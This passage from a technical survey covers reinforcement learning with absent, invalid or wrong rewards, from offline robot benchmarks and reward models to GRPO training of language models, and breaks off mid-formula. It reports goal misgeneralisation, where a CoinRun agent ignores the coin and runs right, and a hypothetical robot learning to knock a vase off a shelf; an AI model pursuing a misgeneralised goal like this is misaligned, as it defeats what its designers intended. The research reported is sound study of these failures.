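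The constraint can also be useful. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from 16 datasets of a safety benchmark and trained ATAC on the rest, with no further safety measures. It stayed within the benchmark's limit on nine tasks, compared with seven for the best specialised safety algorithm for each task. However, ATAC usually earned less reward, and on the four tasks that involved driving in circles it exceeded the limit by factors of about three to six. These results come from only three random seeds.

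### Deleted falls and tuned settings

In the hopper and walker runs with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the steps in which the robot falls, as well as changing the reward. A recorded fall would count as a valid ending, so an agent could fall over without leaving the data. To separate the effects of the two changes, they also trained agents with the true reward on the data without falls.

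The deletion raised ATAC's score only slightly on the hopper's medium data, from 84.8 to 88.1, but from 5.6 to 18.8 on its random data. Most of the apparent advantage of zeros (22.6) and random rewards (18.4) over the true reward on the random data therefore comes from the deletion. Only the reversed reward (30.5) still looks clearly better than the true reward.

The deletion also distorts the comparison between algorithms. With the true reward, CQL scored 81.4 on the walker's original medium data but 2.1 once the falls were removed. The missing endings alone could therefore explain its score of 2.0 with zero rewards, which might otherwise be mistaken for extreme sensitivity to wrong rewards. Li and colleagues suspect that value estimates become unstable without endings.

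Tuning also complicates the results, because it relied on the true reward. For each dataset and each kind of reward, they tried up to four settings that affect how pessimistic an algorithm is, and kept the one with the best true score. On the hopper's medium data, the chosen value for ATAC was 100 with zero and random rewards but 1 with reversed rewards. They then trained ten new agents with the chosen setting, which guards against lucky runs, but an engineer without the true reward couldn't choose the setting this way. The decision transformer had no such tuning, and it scored between 62.4 and 63.5 on the hopper's medium data whatever the reward.

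The basic effect has some independent support. Daniel Shin, Anca Dragan and Daniel Brown found that another algorithm, AWR, learned well from zero or random rewards on D4RL's robot tasks. Li and colleagues did not know of this result when they submitted their paper. They recommend benchmarking every algorithm with wrong rewards as well as true ones, because a high score may otherwise reflect the survival instinct rather than any ability to maximise return.

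### Filling in zeros when some rewards are known

More commonly, there is a small dataset with rewards and a much larger one without. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested the simplest remedy, giving every unlabelled step a reward of zero and training on both datasets. They first shifted the rewards so that zero was the lowest possible in the task, and therefore a pessimistic value.

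In their analysis, more data reduces sampling error by giving the agent a better picture of where its actions lead, but the false zeros introduce bias. In their bound, the sampling error grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), while the bias grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the sampling error term by about 100 and the bias term by 10, so the extra data is most useful in long tasks.

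The bias disappears if the labels are a random sample. If 10% of all steps have labels, evenly spread, the average recorded reward for each state and action is 10% of the true one, and multiplying every reward by 0.1 doesn't change which policy is best. Uneven labeling can change it. If half the steps in the kitchen have labels but only a tenth of those in the greenhouse, a true kitchen reward of 0.4 averages 0.2 and a true greenhouse reward of 1 averages 0.1, so the kitchen wrongly looks better.

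Yu and colleagues tested the method on the hopper with 10,000 labelled steps and about a million unlabelled ones, using CQL and ten random seeds. The "selected" column is for a version that uses an unlabelled step only if its cautious value estimate is high compared with the labelled steps' estimates.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | All data, zeros | Selected data, zeros | All data, true rewards |
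|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Adding data with zero rewards lowered the score in two rows, for different reasons. With expert labels and medium unlabelled data, the true rewards gave almost the same poor score as the zeros (64.6 and 64.8), so the added data itself caused the drop. With medium labels and random unlabelled data, the true rewards raised the score to 38.9 while the zeros lowered it to 9.9, so the false zeros caused the drop. Selecting the data reversed most of it.

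In the last row, the dataset has rewards only for random movements, and every expert step has a reward of zero. The agent still scored 95.9. Li and colleagues' account of expert data would explain this, since staying within a mostly expert dataset means acting mostly like an expert. But the score doesn't clearly confirm their account, because in their own runs CQL failed on the hopper's expert data with zero rewards after they had deleted the falls.

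#### Zeros or a reward model

Instead, a reward model can label the remaining data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses a method of this kind. In Parisi and colleagues' grids, a reward model was the only treatment of ⊥ that always worked, but Yu and colleagues found that filling in zeros usually did better. In a maze task with 10,000 labelled steps, an agent scored 82.7 with zeros, 17.2 when trained on the labelled data alone, and 0 with a reward model.

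The difference probably comes from how the model gets its data. In the grids, the agent could go and observe the missing rewards. With fixed data, a neural network has to predict rewards in unfamiliar states from a few labels. Yu and colleagues suggest that the agent then seeks out states where the prediction is too high. A zero is never too high if it is the lowest reward in the task, so it can't mislead the agent this way.

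When they trained agents to open and close doors and drawers, filling in missing rewards with zeros gave an average success rate of 56%, compared with 41% for a reward model. For closing the door, however, the reward model reached 99% and zeros only 12%. With selected data, zeros averaged 71% across the tasks.

### Choosing which states to label

If labels are expensive, the experimenter has to choose which states to label. Chaudhari and colleagues study this choice, which they call reward selection. They start with recordings that have no rewards and let the experimenter reveal the reward in a limited number of states. They then train with Q-learning on the recordings, using Yu and colleagues' rule for the rewards that are still missing.

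They first compared rules for choosing which states to label without knowing the rewards, and the best rule depended on the task. One rule favours states that occur often in the recordings, and another chooses at random from all states. Random choice did much better in a world of two rooms, where the agent must pass through a doorway that the recordings rarely include. With half the states labelled, the agent earned an average of 0.7 out of a possible 1 with random choice and 0.2 with frequent states. On a branching tree of states, favouring frequent states did better, and the agent earned 15.4 compared with 13.2 for random choice.

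A third rule first chooses frequent states, then gradually shifts to those that lead to the most valuable state found so far. It did well in most tasks once there were enough labels to make the value estimates informative, but in the two-room world it did no better than choosing frequent states.

An experimenter who can test trained policies can do better. Trying every set of 25 states out of 50 would take more than 10¹⁴ tests, or about 120,000 years at 2,000 tests a minute. Adding states one at a time, each time choosing the one that improves the policy most, takes at most 1,250 tests. This method came close to the best possible result. Each test gives only the policy's total score, but running one could mean putting an unfinished policy into service.

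Chaudhari and colleagues then looked for patterns in the best selections:

- States on the best route come first, often starting with the goal itself. Once the goal has a label, its value spreads backwards through unlabelled states, so the agent doesn't need a label for every step.
- Where actions have random outcomes, states close to the best route also matter, because the agent has to find its way back after a slip.
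- Dangerous states need labels early, because an agent that reads a missing penalty as zero walks straight into it, as in Parisi and colleagues' Penalty grid.

Filling in the lowest reward instead would keep the agent away from unlabelled dangers, but it would make every unlabelled state on the way to the goal look just as dangerous.

### Copying the recorded behaviour

Chaudhari and colleagues' other rule for unlabelled states is to imitate the recordings, without assuming anything about the missing reward. It relies instead on whoever produced the recordings having had a reason for their actions. If a careful owner always steered the robot around a trap, a robot trained to imitate the owner will usually avoid it too, even if nobody labelled the trap.

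Behaviour cloning is the extreme case, in which the agent copies everywhere. In Li and colleagues' tests, copying scored 110.6 on the hopper's expert recordings, 26.7 on its medium-replay recordings and 3.6 on recordings of random movements. ATAC with a reward of zero everywhere scored higher on the last two, with 65.7 and 22.6, because it could use the early endings of bad recordings. On the half-cheetah's medium-expert data, where no recording ends early, copying scored 67.9 and ATAC with zeros only 46.4.

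## Neural networks where no reward was given

Pessimistic offline algorithms keep an agent close to its data, but most other algorithms don't. In a table of value estimates, an entry that the agent never updates keeps its starting value. A neural network computes every output from one shared set of weights, so an update in one state also changes the outputs in others, including states where no reward was given.

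A neural network produces an output for every state, even where the reward is undefined. A reward model fills in the missing reward by extrapolating from the rewards it was trained on. A policy network still picks a definite action where no reward has influenced the choice.

### Rewards for impossible images

In Talvitie's spaceship game, the learned simulator can produce a garbled image when a bullet hits a target. The real game defines no reward for that image, but the reward model assigns it one anyway, which affects the agent's choice of action. For each possible action, the agent simulates 50 random continuations of 20 steps and adds up the discounted rewards in each. It then takes the action with the highest average total.

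Suppose the agent fires and the bullet hits a bullseye three steps later. With γ = 0.9, the shot is worth −1 + 0.729 × 20 = 13.58 in the real game. In the simulation, the image of the explosion is garbled, so a reward function that works perfectly in the real game does not detect it and returns 0. The simulated shot is therefore worth −1, and the agent has no reason to fire.

Earlier error bounds treated every wrong image as if it caused the largest possible error in the reward. Talvitie proves a tighter one, for games without randomness and simulated actions that don't depend on the current image. The average error in the simulated values is at most

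Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · E |R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(zₜ, aₜ)|

Here sₜ is the real state at step t, and zₜ is the simulator's state after the same actions. R is the real reward, R̂ is the reward model's prediction, and E is the average over starting points and action sequences. In the example, the sum is 14.58 for the reward function that checks for explosions. It would be 0 for a model that returned 20 for the garbled image. Talvitie notes that a simulator quite unlike the real game might even give the best reward predictions.

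The bound suggests how to train the reward model:

1. Start the real game and the simulator in the same state, and run the same actions in both.
2. Pair the simulator's image at each step with the reward from the real game at that step.
3. Train the reward model on these pairs.
4. Plan with the new model, use the plan to help collect more data, and repeat.

The garbled image then gets a reward of 20, because the real game gave 20 at that point.

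Talvitie compared this method with a hand-written reward function that checks for explosions and with a reward model trained only on real images. He tested them in three versions of the game, with 50 trials each. He trained the simulator either on real images or on its own output. Training it on its own output keeps its errors from accumulating.

When the simulator could in principle predict every pixel, all the combinations worked reasonably well. In another version, the bullseyes moved from side to side, and the simulator couldn't determine their direction from a single image. Planning with a simulator trained on real images then failed badly, but pairing its images with real rewards was enough for the agent to beat random play. In the version where the patch is too small, the hand-written reward function failed with both simulators, and the reward model trained on real images did poorly.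 With the paired data and the simulator trained on its own output, the agent did about as well as one with a perfect simulator.

The learned reward models generally beat the hand-written function, even when trained only on real images. The hand-written function rewards only exact explosions, while a learned model also gives some reward to images that resemble one. Talvitie calls this luck, since ordinary training does nothing to make a reward model extrapolate usefully.

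His remedy works because every simulated image has a real counterpart with a known reward. It also requires restarting the real game from chosen states, which is easy in software but hard in a physical setting such as a kitchen. The tests cover only one small game.

### Watering the other half of the room

Mohammedalamen and Bowling put a plant-watering robot in a room where it receives rewards only in the left half. In the right half, the real rewards are hidden and the robot always receives ⊥ instead. Their reward model is a neural network that takes in the part of the room around the robot, and they train it only on steps from the left half. The Q-network, which estimates action values, learns from the predicted rewards in both halves.

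The robot learned to water plants properly on both sides and earned almost the same reward in each half. Mohammedalamen and Bowling attribute the small difference to the walls, which make some views on the right look unfamiliar. The other treatments did worse. A robot that filled in 0 for the missing reward neglected the plants on the right and often spilled water on the floor. One that skipped the update when the reward was missing watered only some of those plants, avoiding the ones near walls.

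Formally, this problem is still unsolvable. If watering had been harmful on the right, the robot would have received the same data and watered just as much. It succeeded because the rewards were the same on both sides and because the reward model's input doesn't include whether monitoring is on. A minimax-optimal robot would have assumed the worst and stayed on the left.

In a simpler test, the robot could ask for monitoring anywhere, with a penalty of 0.2 per step. The room has more than 10²¹ possible states, far too many for a table. With a reward model, the robot soon learned to water without asking. When it filled in 0 for missing rewards, it asked all the time, and when it skipped the update, it asked only when watering. The pattern was the reverse in Parisi and colleagues' simplest grid. A robot that fills in 0 should prefer unmonitored walking, which it records as 0, to monitored walking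 at −0.2, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling don't explain why it asked anyway. Shared weights may have affected the robot that skips updates. It never directly trains its estimates for not asking, but they change whenever the network's other estimates do.

After about 6 million training steps, the robot with the reward model began to earn less reward and to ask for monitoring again. The decline in the half-monitored room started between 5 and 7 million steps. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect that the networks gradually lose their ability to adapt, but call the evidence preliminary.

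### Watering cacti

The same generalisation failed when Mohammedalamen and Bowling added four cacti to the right half of the room. Watering a cactus earns −1, but the robot never sees this reward, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants. The robot that filled in 0 for the missing rewards didn't water the cacti, but it didn't water the plants beside them either.

A simplified reward model shows how this can happen. Its three inputs encode what is in a cell, with 110 for a plant, 011 for a cactus and 000 for bare floor. The model predicts the reward for watering a cell by adding the weights of the inputs that are 1 to a base value. In this example, all the plants are dry. From the left half of the room, the model learns that watering floor earns −0.2 and watering a plant earns 1. The base value must then be −0.2, and the first two weights must add up to 1.2.

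The data doesn't determine how to divide the 1.2. If all weights start at 0, training raises the first two equally, to 0.6 each, and leaves the third at 0. The prediction for a cactus is then −0.2 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.4, which is higher than the 0 for waiting, so the robot waters it. Weights of 2, −0.8 and 0 would fit the same data perfectly and predict the correct −1. More data from the left half can't distinguish between these two sets of weights.

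In the 2026 journal version of their paper, Mohammedalamen and Bowling measure this overgeneralisation by dividing the reward model's mean squared error on hidden rewards by its error on visible ones. A ratio near 1 means the model extrapolates well. The ratio was 1.004 ± 0.013 in the half-monitored room without cacti and about 2 billion with them.

The second figure has a spread of ±6.83 × 10¹³, which makes it meaningless as a measure of size. The error on the left approaches zero as training continues, so the ratio keeps growing even if the predictions for cacti stay the same. If the hidden error is 0.3, the ratio is 3,000 when the visible error is 0.0001 and 3 million when it is 0.0000001. The robot's behaviour is clearer evidence, and it was consistent enough across ten random seeds to show that the failure wasn't due to chance.

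### Learning when to be cautious

One way to protect the cacti is to program the robot to avoid anything unfamiliar, but then someone has to define "unfamiliar" for each task. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Learning to Be Cautious* that an agent should instead work out when to be cautious from its own uncertainty about the reward. They demonstrated this on a series of tasks in which the cautious behaviour became less and less obvious.

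The method trains many reward models on the same data, each from different random starting weights. In the simplified example, the third weight does not affect any prediction in the left half of the room, so training leaves it at its starting value. The models' predictions therefore agree for plants and differ for cacti.

Suppose ten models have third weights of −0.9, −0.7 and so on up to 0.9, with the other weights as before. All ten predict a reward of 1 for watering a plant. For a cactus, their predictions range from −0.5 to 1.3. The average is 0.4, so a robot that relies on the average waters the cactus. The five lowest predictions average −0.1 and the lowest is −0.5, so a robot that relies on either of these leaves it alone. All three robots still water the plants, because even the lowest prediction for a plant is 1.

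The k-of-N method draws N models at random, improves the policy against the average of the k worst, and repeats. The ratio of k to N sets how cautious the policy is. Unlike Monitored MBIE-EB, the method is pessimistic only where the models disagree.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested it in a botanical garden. The left half now contained both plants and cacti with visible rewards, and the right half also had four plants of new types. They trained 500 reward models, each taking about ten minutes, and ran 50 rounds with ten models per round. The table compares the policies over 30 seeds with predictions from the simplified model. Fitting that model to rewards of −0.2 for floor, 1 for plants and −1 for cacti gives weights of about 1.07, 0.13 and −0.93.

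| Plant type (right half) | Simplified prediction | Waterings per episode, one reward model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, ordinary plant | 1.00 | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| 100, new | 0.87 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 111, new | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 010, new | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 101, new | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
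| 001, new | −1.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The simplified model gets the order of the new plants right, which suggests that much of the robot's behaviour towards these plants follows from how the designers happened to encode them. Mohammedalamen and Bowling give a similar explanation for type 100, which is the exact opposite of a cactus and which they call a "super-plant".

The cautious policies watered type 100 about a fifth as often as the policy with one reward model, and still watered ordinary plants more often than that policy did. However, most of the drop from 4.01 to 0.75 also occurs with 10-of-10, which averages all ten models without any pessimism. The 4.01 figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 8.02. For type 111, averaging made no difference, and pessimism roughly halved a watering rate that was already low.

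There is also no stated reward for watering the new plants, so the experiment shows that the robot became more cautious but not that it made better choices. If a new species needed a lot of water, the same caution would harm it. And the method can't help where all the models make the same mistake, because it treats their agreement as knowledge.

### What an untrained network does

A policy network also has to choose actions before any reward has changed its weights. Adamczyk (2025), in *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, found that such a network tends to travel in nearly straight lines, unlike a program that picks at random among equal estimates.

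The reason is that a network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs. If its first action moves the agent a little to the left, the next state is close to the first one, so the next action is probably also a move to the left. Adamczyk proves a bound for simple environments without randomness. If the first action would move the agent by c per step, then after t steps its distance from the straight line is at most

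½ · δ · Lₐ · L_π · t²

where δ is the longest possible step, Lₐ measures how strongly a change in the action affects the next state, and L_π measures how strongly a change in the state affects the action. Suppose c and δ are both about 0.1, Lₐ is 1 and L_π is 0.1. After four steps the agent has moved about 0.4 and is at most 0.08 off the line. After 20 steps the bound has grown to 2, as large as the distance travelled, so it no longer guarantees a straight path.

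If the software draws new random weights at every step, successive actions lose this connection and the agent wanders. Adamczyk compared both kinds of movement in a space divided by a barrier with a narrow opening. Agents with a fixed network often missed the opening because they kept going straight, and those with new weights at every step got through only slowly. Using one network for the first part of the journey and redrawing the weights afterwards worked better. Adamczyk simulated a toy problem, did not measure numerically how well each agent explored, and left networks that estimate values, as in Q-learning, to future work.

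The result means that if a robot never receives a reward, the random seed can determine which wall it hits. Restarting the robot from the same place doesn't change this, because the same weights produce the same path.

### Replacing aimless movement

Many agents move at random when they have no reward, because their software explores by choosing random actions. Machado and Bowling (2016) call this aimless dithering in *Learning Purposeful Behaviour in the Absence of Rewards*. An agent that steps left or right at random for 1,000 steps typically ends up only about 32 (√1000) positions from its start, because most of its steps cancel out.

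They proposed giving the agent purposes that it derives from its own experience. For example, if an agent happens to leave a building, the light, the temperature and the ground all change at once. The algorithm treats such a combined change as one purpose, "being outside", and proceeds in four steps:

1. The agent acts at random and records how its observations change from each step to the next.
2. A standard statistical method, singular value decomposition, groups the changes that tend to occur together.
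3. For each group, the agent learns one policy that produces the change and another that reverses it. The reward is how closely each observed change matches the group.
4. The agent adds these policies to its list of actions. Choosing one commits it to that behaviour until it can make no more progress. It then returns to the first step.

Machado and Bowling tested this on a ring of 4,096 positions without rewards, using 30 runs. With single steps only, the agent got an average of 29.3 positions away from its start. The average rose to 168.7 after one round of learning and 298.9 after five. Individual runs varied widely, with standard deviations larger than the averages in every round after learning began (320.8 in the last one).

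The agent's goals depended on how its designers had encoded its position on the ring. It received this position as a 12-digit binary number and learned to flip individual digits.

The method was meant to help agents find rare rewards, and moving further from the start helps with this. Where an agent never receives a reward, the method replaces aimless behaviour with directed behaviour that is no more likely to be wanted. A household robot exploring this way might discover that pushing a vase off a shelf changes many of its observations at once, and then learn to do it reliably.

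### Carrying an old goal into a new level

A trained network's behaviour in unfamiliar states comes from what it learned elsewhere. Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then moved the coin to random places and tested the agent without further training.

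The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward function was correct and applied to the new levels too. But in training, the coin had always been at the end of the level, so the agent's rewards fitted "reach the coin" and "go right" equally well. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation.

The CoinRun agent's failure differs from reward misspecification, in which an agent behaves in an unwanted way but still scores highly on the reward it was trained on. The CoinRun agent scored poorly on its training reward. Its failure also differs from simple incompetence. In a small grid, Langosco and colleagues compared whether an agent's path was better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by a fixed rule without one. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that an agent that went to the goal's old location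 was pursuing a goal, compared with 0.07 for one that got stuck when it started somewhere new. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent miss it much less often in the tests, and more such levels helped further. These levels distinguished between the two goals, which ordinary levels could not do in any number, because they fit both. Even when trained only on ordinary levels, the agent picked up the coin slightly more often than an agent that couldn't see it, so it hadn't learned to ignore the coin completely.

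That the agent learned to "go right" is a hypothesis, and it could instead have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Its value estimates were nevertheless highest just before the wall. In 950 images, the estimates also rose near the end of the level but didn't noticeably depend on the coin. The same rewards had thus produced different errors in the value estimates and in the policy, so the estimates would have been a misleading guide to what the agent was going to do.

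Other games gave similar results. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered. In another maze, an agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, which were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chests. It sometimes even tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

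Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour with several random seeds. This consistency distinguishes an inherited default from the straight paths of an untrained network, which change direction with the seed. The designer has to change the training to change an inherited default.

### Instincts built in on purpose

A designer can also add a fallback that doesn't depend on what the agent learns. Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, took the idea from animals, which avoid some dangers without learning about them. For instance, rats that have never met a carnivore still avoid a compound in carnivore urine.

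Their agent has two networks. The policy network learns from rewards in the usual way, and the instinct network modifies its actions when they could lead into danger. The training has an outer and an inner loop:

- In the outer loop, an evolutionary search tries many combinations of instinct network and starting weights for the policy network, and keeps those that do well.
- In the inner loop, each agent learns its own task by trial and error. Its policy network changes, but its instinct network stays fixed.

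After the search, the agent can learn a new goal while the instinct network continues to block dangerous actions. This matters most early in training, when the policy network has learned little and tries many actions at random. It could also help where the rewards for the new task are missing, since the instinct network works without them.

*Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (2021) notes that running a whole learning process for every candidate takes a lot of computation. It instead trains an instinct network in advance and transfers it between tasks. It also warns against making the network too restrictive, because an agent learns little if it can hardly act.

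Unlike Li and colleagues' survival instinct, a designed instinct network targets particular dangers, so someone has to decide what counts as dangerous and penalize agents for it during the search. Undefined rewards in a later task then do less harm, but only for hazards that resemble the earlier ones, because the instinct network is also a neural network and has to extrapolate when it meets something new.

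## Language models trained with absent, invalid or uninformative rewards

A language model learns from human text before reinforcement learning begins, so its default behaviour is much richer than that of a game-playing network that starts from random weights. Developers often use mathematics or programming questions for the reinforcement learning, because a program can check the answers.

The model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The state is the text so far, each action adds one token, and the policy is the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. When the answer is complete, the checker compares the final result with the known answer and returns a reward, typically 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

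### Comparing answers to the same question

A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024. It doesn't use a value network, which saves memory, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Instead, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and GRPO gives each answer i an advantage:

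Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes every token of an answer more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

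If all four answers are wrong, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0, and the formula gives 0/0. The version in *OR Else* (2026) avoids this by never dividing by less than a small positive number δ. Each advantage is then 0/δ = 0, so the rewards have no effect on the model. The same happens if all four answers are correct, or if all four rewards are missing and the software fills in the same number for each.

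The model can still change in other ways. The formula in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes a separate term that pulls the model back towards a fixed reference copy, regardless of the rewards. Updates from other questions also change the weights the model uses for this one.

Adding 2 to all four rewards changes nothing in GRPO, because the mean also rises by 2. As in the spare room example, the shift causes problems if it skips a filled-in reward, for instance when the software gives one answer in a group a fixed reward and adds 2 only to the others.

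Groups with equal rewards are common when questions are very hard or very easy. If a model solves a question 2% of the time, about 72% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct answer. If it solves a question 95% of the time, all 16 answers are correct in about 44% of groups.

*DAPO* (2025), a paper by a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, proposes discarding such groups and drawing new questions until the batch is full. The team trained a model with 32 billion parameters and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils. Adding this filter as the last of several changes raised the score from 42% to 50%. But the filter can't supply the missing information about a question that the model never solves, because it only moves the computation to other questions.

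### Answers that cannot be scored

By default, the DAPO team gave a punitive reward to answers that reached the maximum length before giving a result. They note that this can penalise sound reasoning merely for being long, and so confuse the model about which reasoning is valid.

GRPO compares answers with each other, so how one answer is treated affects the whole group. Suppose a group contains one correct answer, two wrong ones and one that was cut off. The table gives the advantages under four treatments of the cut-off answer.

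| Treatment of the cut-off answer | Correct answer | Each wrong answer | Cut-off answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0, like a wrong answer | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Penalty of −1 | 1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Reward of 0 in the average, but no update | 1.73 | −0.58 | No update |
| Removed from the group | 1.41 | −0.71 | No update |

With the penalty, the model no longer learns to avoid the two wrong answers, because their reward now equals the group average. How the cut-off answer is treated matters even more if the other three answers are all correct. Removing it leaves three equal rewards and no update. Giving it 0 produces an advantage of 0.58 for each correct answer and −1.73 for the cut-off one, so the entire update depends on a filled-in reward.

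DAPO first tried masking, which excludes cut-off answers from the update. This made training more stable and raised the AIME score from 30% to 36%. It then introduced a length penalty that is zero up to 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to one point at the limit of 20,480. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point and still earns 0.5.

The gradual penalty raised the score from 38% to 41%. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because the team added each change to the previous ones and made another change in between. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so a six-point gain means solving about two more of them, even when averaged over 32 attempts. The team's table gives one score per step, with no margin of error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists both techniques but describes the gradual penalty as a replacement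 for masking.

A potential drawback of masking is that no update discourages the model from rambling until it reaches the length limit. Updates do make finished wrong answers less probable, which can make unfinished ones relatively more probable. The gradual penalty discourages rambling, but it also makes the model prefer shorter reasoning even when a long answer would have been correct.

The checker may also be unable to parse a complete answer. DAPO gives a reward of 1 if the checker finds the answer equivalent to the known one and −1 otherwise, so a correct answer in a notation the checker cannot parse gets the same reward as a wrong one. DAPO reduced this problem by rewriting questions so that every answer in its set of about 17,000 problems was an integer. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c.

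A tool failure can also make a reward invalid, as when a server crashes while testing a program the model wrote. If crashes occur at random, leaving out the affected answers shrinks the dataset without favouring any kind of answer, whereas scoring them as 0 adds noise. But if the model's program caused the crash, for instance by using up all the memory, leaving out the answer hides a real fault. A fixed rule for all crashes will be wrong in one of these cases, so the software needs to record the cause. DAPO's tests cover only answers that are too long, so they don't settle how to treat crashes.

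### Random and incorrect rewards

A checker needs a known answer to compare with, and many questions don't have one. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much known answers contribute to training by replacing them with increasingly poor substitutes. They trained models with GRPO on mathematics questions, sampling 16 answers per question, with no penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model. They measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

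The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had trained specially for mathematics. It solved 49.4% of the problems at the start. The table lists its gains after 300 training steps.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The model's own most common answer among 64 attempts before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that won such a vote | 24.1 |
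| Random | Any answer, with a probability of 1/2 | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the box that the instructions ask for | 13.8 |

Majority voting is a form of imputation for questions without a known answer. Rewards based on the majority vote did almost as well here as rewards based on the correct answers, but so did rewards that contained no information about correctness, so this result alone is weak support for majority voting. Shao and colleagues also tried test-time reinforcement learning, a published method that trains on the majority vote, on ten models. It consistently helped the Qwen models but often failed to help the others.

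As a control, every answer received a reward of 0, and the model didn't change, which agrees with the calculation for equal rewards. Giving each answer a reward of 1 with probability 0.001 eventually produced large gains, although a batch of 1,024 answers then contains only about one such reward. GRPO magnifies that reward, because the only answer with a reward of 1 in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.9, while the other 15 get −0.26 each.

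#### Differences between models

The gains depended strongly on the model. Shao and colleagues link this to "code reasoning", in which a model writes a Python program as part of its answer and predicts the program's output without running it. The next table compares five models before training. The last column describes how random, incorrect and format rewards affected their accuracy.

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Effect of uninformative or wrong rewards |
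|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | Large gains |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | Gains, but slow with random rewards |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | Clear gains except with random rewards |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | Little change or a loss |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | – | Little change or a loss |

(For Qwen2.5-Math-7B without code, the paper gives both 28.0% and 35.0%, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.)

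After training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in up to 95.6% of its answers. If its accuracy with code and its accuracy without code had each stayed the same, this change would have raised its score by 10 points to about 59.5%, a little under half of the 21.4 points it gained.

Experiments that directly changed code use also suggest that it explains only part of the effect. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. They then rewarded only answers that contained no Python. The format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward helped as much as before on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues suspect that training can bring out other useful behaviors, such as less repetition.

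The incorrect rewards also carry some useful information. Shao and colleagues note that many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them may be mostly sound. The model also has to produce a readable result to earn the reward. Incorrect rewards reduced the use of code in Qwen2.5-7B, which does worse with code, whereas merely strengthening the most common habit would have increased it. Random rewards, which can't favour good reasoning, gave this model no clear gain.

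### How random rewards can have a direction

Random rewards should cancel out. Any token is as likely to appear in a lucky answer as in an unlucky one, and the average advantage is 0. Shao and colleagues trace the remaining effect to clipping, a safeguard that GRPO takes over from PPO. GRPO makes several updates from each batch of answers, eight in their experiments. For each token it tracks the ratio ρ between the token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the answer. The training objective for the token is

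min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

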